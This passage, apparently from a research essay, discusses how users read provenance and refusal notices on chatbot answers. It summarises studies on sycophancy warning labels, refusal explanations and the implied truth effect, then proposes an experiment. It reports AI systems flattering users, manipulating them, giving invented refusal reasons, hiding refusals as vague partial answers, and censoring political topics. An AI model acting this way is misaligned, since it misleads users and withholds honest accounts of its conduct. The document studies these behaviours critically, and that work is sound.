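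*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar difference when people checked AI answers against a document. An AI-written explanation made them accept too many mistakes. Relevant passages let them work faster than the full document did, and about as accurately.

A training-stage notice would probably work more like an explanation than a source, because it would sound informative but users could not open it and compare it with the answer. Some people might still prefer it. In a small test described in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), a participant complained that the supporting passages looked like search results and said "provenance should explain why this answer". A notice could meet that request but make users worse at judging the answer.

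### Labels that change opinions but not decisions

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a label about a model's general behavior. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took the user's side. The banner above the chat had either no message, a statement that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a statement that this can harm people's relationships and well-being.

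The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot (Cohen's d between 0.11 and 0.18, where 0.2 counts as small). They did not reliably change the chatbot's influence on how right people felt they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The flattery in this experiment came from a system prompt, and the banner described the flattery but not where it came from. A notice that mentioned only the training stage would give users less information about what to watch for, so it seems unlikely to protect them better than the banner's explicit warning did.

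Other labels show the same gap. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matched claims in an AI's answers to evidence in research papers. It lowered trust among 26 participants (d = 0.44) but did not significantly change how much they relied on the AI, though a study this small could easily have missed a change. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Telling them that an AI or a human expert had written it did not significantly change how persuasive it was. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative British sample, also found few effects beyond lower ratings of accuracy.

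By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation gave people some protection against a model trying to change their minds. People may find it easier to resist a political argument than praise for their own behavior. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood, a feeling their labels did not change.

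### What people conclude when there is no notice

Labels also affect how people judge unlabeled items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes the "implied truth" effect, known from earlier misinformation research. When some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain how the labeling works.

The effect seems to extend to AI labels. In an experiment summarized in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels on AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with them. But the labels also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and more skeptical of true claims illustrated with AI-generated ones. The participants treated information about the picture as information about the claim. Users could similarly treat a notice about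 a model's training as information about whether its answer is true.

These experiments tested content from many sources, whereas a chatbot's answers all come from one product. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no such effect for refusals. Their 599 participants did not rate a system's answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it never did. So people don't always assume an answer is reliable just because the system withheld others. This is reassuring, but the only reasons any refusal gave were missing or conflicting information, and none came with a notice about a filter.

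Even if few users make this mistake, a missing notice is poor evidence that nothing influenced the answer. Post-training shapes every answer a tuned model gives but creates no event to log, and a deployer's instructions may affect all of a product's answers. A chatbot could display "No filter blocked this answer" every time, but some users would read that as "nobody influenced this answer". Adding "The model's training and this company's instructions affect all answers" would make the notice more accurate, though people might soon stop reading it if they saw it every day.

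### Refusals and the reasons for them

Users of current models seldom learn that a rule or filter caused a refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the reasons the models gave for refusing. About 70% of the refusals called the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong, and 23% gave no reason. Only 6% mentioned the company's policies or the model's guidelines, and 1% said the model was unable to help. The study did not test how users react, but a person with a harmless purpose could easily feel accused.

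A reason can make a refusal more acceptable. Nahar and colleagues had participants read 18 answers, of which none, two or four were refusals. Adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when there were two, but the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 when there were four was not statistically significant. Participants were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they recognized that the false answers were less accurate.

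The reasons in this experiment were invented. The chatbot said it had found too little or conflicting information, but the questions had known answers and the researchers had decided in advance which ones it would refuse. An untrue reason can therefore make people more satisfied with a refusal. A developer who chose notices by user satisfaction might end up with pleasant explanations unrelated to the cause of the refusal.

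Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared several ways of refusing. Their 480 participants each played someone with a good or bad purpose and rated eight exchanges. Participants reacted worst to a bare refusal. Suggesting a safer topic helped somewhat, and giving a reason helped slightly more, especially with how open the model seemed. Participants reacted best to partial compliance, a deliberately vague or incomplete answer without an explicit refusal. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a bare refusal.

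This result is a problem for provenance signals, because participants most liked the refusal that hid the fact that it was one. But they rated each exchange right after reading it and did not have to rely on the answer. Users who later discover that a chatbot has been giving them weakened answers may be much less happy, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone went on to find the help they needed, and helping people do that is the main reason to explain a refusal.

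### Does "trained" mean "censored"?

A notice that the model's training caused a refusal could make users suspect a hidden motive. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) shows how strongly people can react to information about an AI's motives. People talked with an AI designed to manipulate them while the interface pointed out its manipulative tactics. They rated the AI's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among people who did not see the warnings (d = −0.84). Their suspicion was justified, but a training notice would mostly appear on answers that no one had tried to manipulate, and users could not tell from the word "trained" alone which answers deserved suspicion.

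*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) defines censorship as the suppression of politically sensitive content, often because of outside rules or pressure. Most trained refusals don't fit that definition. For example, a model may have learned in post-training to decline requests for stolen passwords, or to say it can't open a missing attachment.

Readers who suspect that a refusal is censorship are sometimes partly right. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, refused questions about political figures most often in Russian, which suggests that their makers had adjusted them for a domestic audience. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Some systems returned an error or a prewritten message, and in other cases the model wrote the refusal itself,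 so censorship can come from a filter as well as from training. It can also take the form of a one-sided answer instead of a refusal. To tell whether an answer was censored, a user needs to know who made the rule and why, and the training stage doesn't show this.

### Is pretraining the model's real opinion?

Users who see post-training as censorship may think pretraining shows what the model would say if it were free to speak. Grok produced text saying its makers had turned down its "woke filters", which encourages this idea. The idea is wrong because of how base models work. None of these experiments tested how common it is.

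A base model continues whatever text it gets. If the text looks like a forum post by someone who thinks the moon landing was faked, the likely continuation defends that theory. If it looks like a history textbook, the likely continuation describes the Apollo program. Both continuations come entirely from pretraining, and neither is more sincere than the other, because a sincere speaker has to hold the view they express. Šekrst found that a base model's "I" usually refers to a human speaker or a fictional character. Its claim to be conscious is therefore no more sincere than a tuned model's denial.

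Pretraining isn't neutral either. Developers decide which web pages to keep and sometimes add text to teach a behavior, such as the polite refusals in RefuseWeb. Even an unfiltered collection would overrepresent people who write a lot online.

Answers that come from pretraining are also not necessarily more accurate. The training objective rewards a base model for predicting a common misconception when that is what comes next in the text. On math problems, the Olmo-3-7B base model scored far below the version trained with reinforcement learning but caught up when researchers supplied a different opening, so its accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. Post-training can make answers worse too, as it did for the model that gave 38 as the number of U.S. states. Answers from either stage have to be checked against the facts.

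### What deployers might do with the same information

Deployers, unlike users, can have software act on a signal automatically. But the person who writes the software's rule might take "trained" to mean "censored", and the software would then repeat that mistake with every request.

Suppose a deployer believes that refusals marked "mainly post-training" are overcautious and sends all of those requests to a more permissive model. Of 1,000 refusals, 600 have that mark, and 10% of refusals are mistaken whichever stage they came from. The rule would send on 60 legitimate requests and 540 that the first model was right to refuse. The deployer might hear only from the 60 users it helped, because people with harmful requests are unlikely to complain about getting an answer.

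A deployer could also trust the signal too much and stop checking answers. For example, a pharmacy might skip its own review of medical answers marked "mainly post-training", assuming the developer had already approved them. This risk is smaller for component fields, because a deployer who misunderstands the "refusal" stop reason can discover the mistake by sending a few requests with known outcomes. A training-stage score usually has no known answer to test against.

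*Neural Transparency* (2025) offers a useful way to study such mistakes. Participants wrote a system prompt for a chatbot. Before talking to it, half of them saw a chart that predicted its personality from the model's internal states. The study aimed to compare how well the two groups could predict the chatbot's behavior, how they revised their prompts and how much they trusted the system. Researchers could do the same with provenance fields, since a deployer who understands a field should be better at predicting what the system will do next.

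### Where to show the information

A provider could give every user a plain reason and a next step, put more detail behind a link, or keep the details for investigators.

| Design | What the user sees | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reason and next step | "A safety filter stopped this answer. If it misunderstood you, try explaining your purpose." | The user can act immediately | A wrong reason sends the user in the wrong direction |
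| Detail on request | The same sentence, with a link to the model's name, the filter's category and perhaps a training-stage estimate | Curious users can learn more without burdening the rest | Few people open it, and those who do may misread the estimate |
| Investigators only | A request ID | Experts can interpret the estimate together with the method behind it | The user has to guess what to do |

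The plain reason seems best for anything the software can log. It should come from the log rather than the model's own account, because invented reasons also make people more satisfied. Accuracy also matters for trust. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people lost more trust after a confident wrong answer than after a hesitant one, and they might react similarly to a chatbot that confidently gave the wrong reason for a refusal.

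Details shown only on request would reach a minority of users. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source, and people may be even less curious about a filter's category than about whether an answer is true. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that sources increased trust for factual and technical questions, but that people largely ignored them for subjective ones. A provider therefore shouldn't put anything behind a link that a user needs in order to act. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that there has been little evidence on what users want to know about system prompts, which contain a deployer's instructions.

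Training-stage estimates fit best in the investigators' file. A user who learns that a refusal came 70% from post-training has no obvious next step, and showing the number makes all five misreadings possible. The designs can also be combined, so that everyone sees a plain sentence, a link leads to the component record, and the estimate stays in the investigators' file.

### An experiment that could test this

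This preference is based on experiments about other signals, so researchers should test it directly. They could randomly assign people to six groups that use the same chatbot:

| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| 1 | No notice |
| 2 | "An AI system wrote this answer" |
| 3 | A plain reason and a next step after each refusal |
| 4 | The same as group 3, with technical details and a training-stage percentage behind a link |
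| 5 | The same as group 3, plus "mainly from pretraining" or "mainly from post-training" |
| 6 | The same as group 3, plus a percentage for each stage |

Group 2 would show whether a notice changes behavior just by being there. For users, the investigators-only design would be almost the same as group 1. Comparing groups 5 and 6 with group 3 would show what the training-stage information adds. Comparing group 6 with group 4 would show whether that information does less harm when it is behind a link.

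Each participant would try to complete twelve tasks, such as changing a flight or checking a medicine's dose, and earn a small payment for each success. The researchers would build the chatbot so that they knew whether each refusal came from a filter, the deployer's instruction or the model itself. After a refusal, participants could explain their purpose, reword the request, contact a staff member, try another service or give up, and the system would respond as a real one would. The chatbot would also give some wrong answers.

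In groups 4 to 6, the researchers would choose the training stage at random, so different people would see the same answer with different notices. This part of the experiment doesn't require a correct way to trace answers, because it tests what people infer from a notice. The researchers would have to tell participants afterward that the stages were made up. Half of the ordinary answers in groups 5 and 6 would have no training-stage notice. If people in those groups trusted the unmarked answers more than group 1 trusted the same answers, that would be evidence of an implied truth effect.

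The main outcome should be how often participants complete the task after a refusal. The researchers should also record separately how often participants accept right answers and wrong ones, because a notice that makes people reject both equally hasn't improved their judgment. At the end, participants would say whether they agree with statements such as "An answer marked 30% pretraining has a 30% chance of being right" and "Someone checked the answers marked post-training". Groups 1 to 3 would see sample notices first, so the researchers could measure how many people misread them this way on first sight. Satisfaction is worth measuring, but the researchers shouldn't use it to choose the best design.

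With 700 people in each group, or 4,200 in all, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two groups. Ibrahim and colleagues planned for the same group size and smallest effect. Groups of this size would also be more than large enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who make a particular misreading. Comparing many pairs of groups would require a stricter statistical test, so the researchers should name in advance the few comparisons that matter most.

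Researchers should test deployers separately. They could give 120 software developers a log of 1,000 responses whose causes were known, and ask them to write rules for when to retry a request, call a staff member or show the answer. Half would get only the component fields, and the other half would also get training-stage scores. The researchers would then run each developer's rules on a second set of responses and count how many were handled wrongly. If the scores led to more mistakes, model developers would have good reason to leave the scores out of the API.
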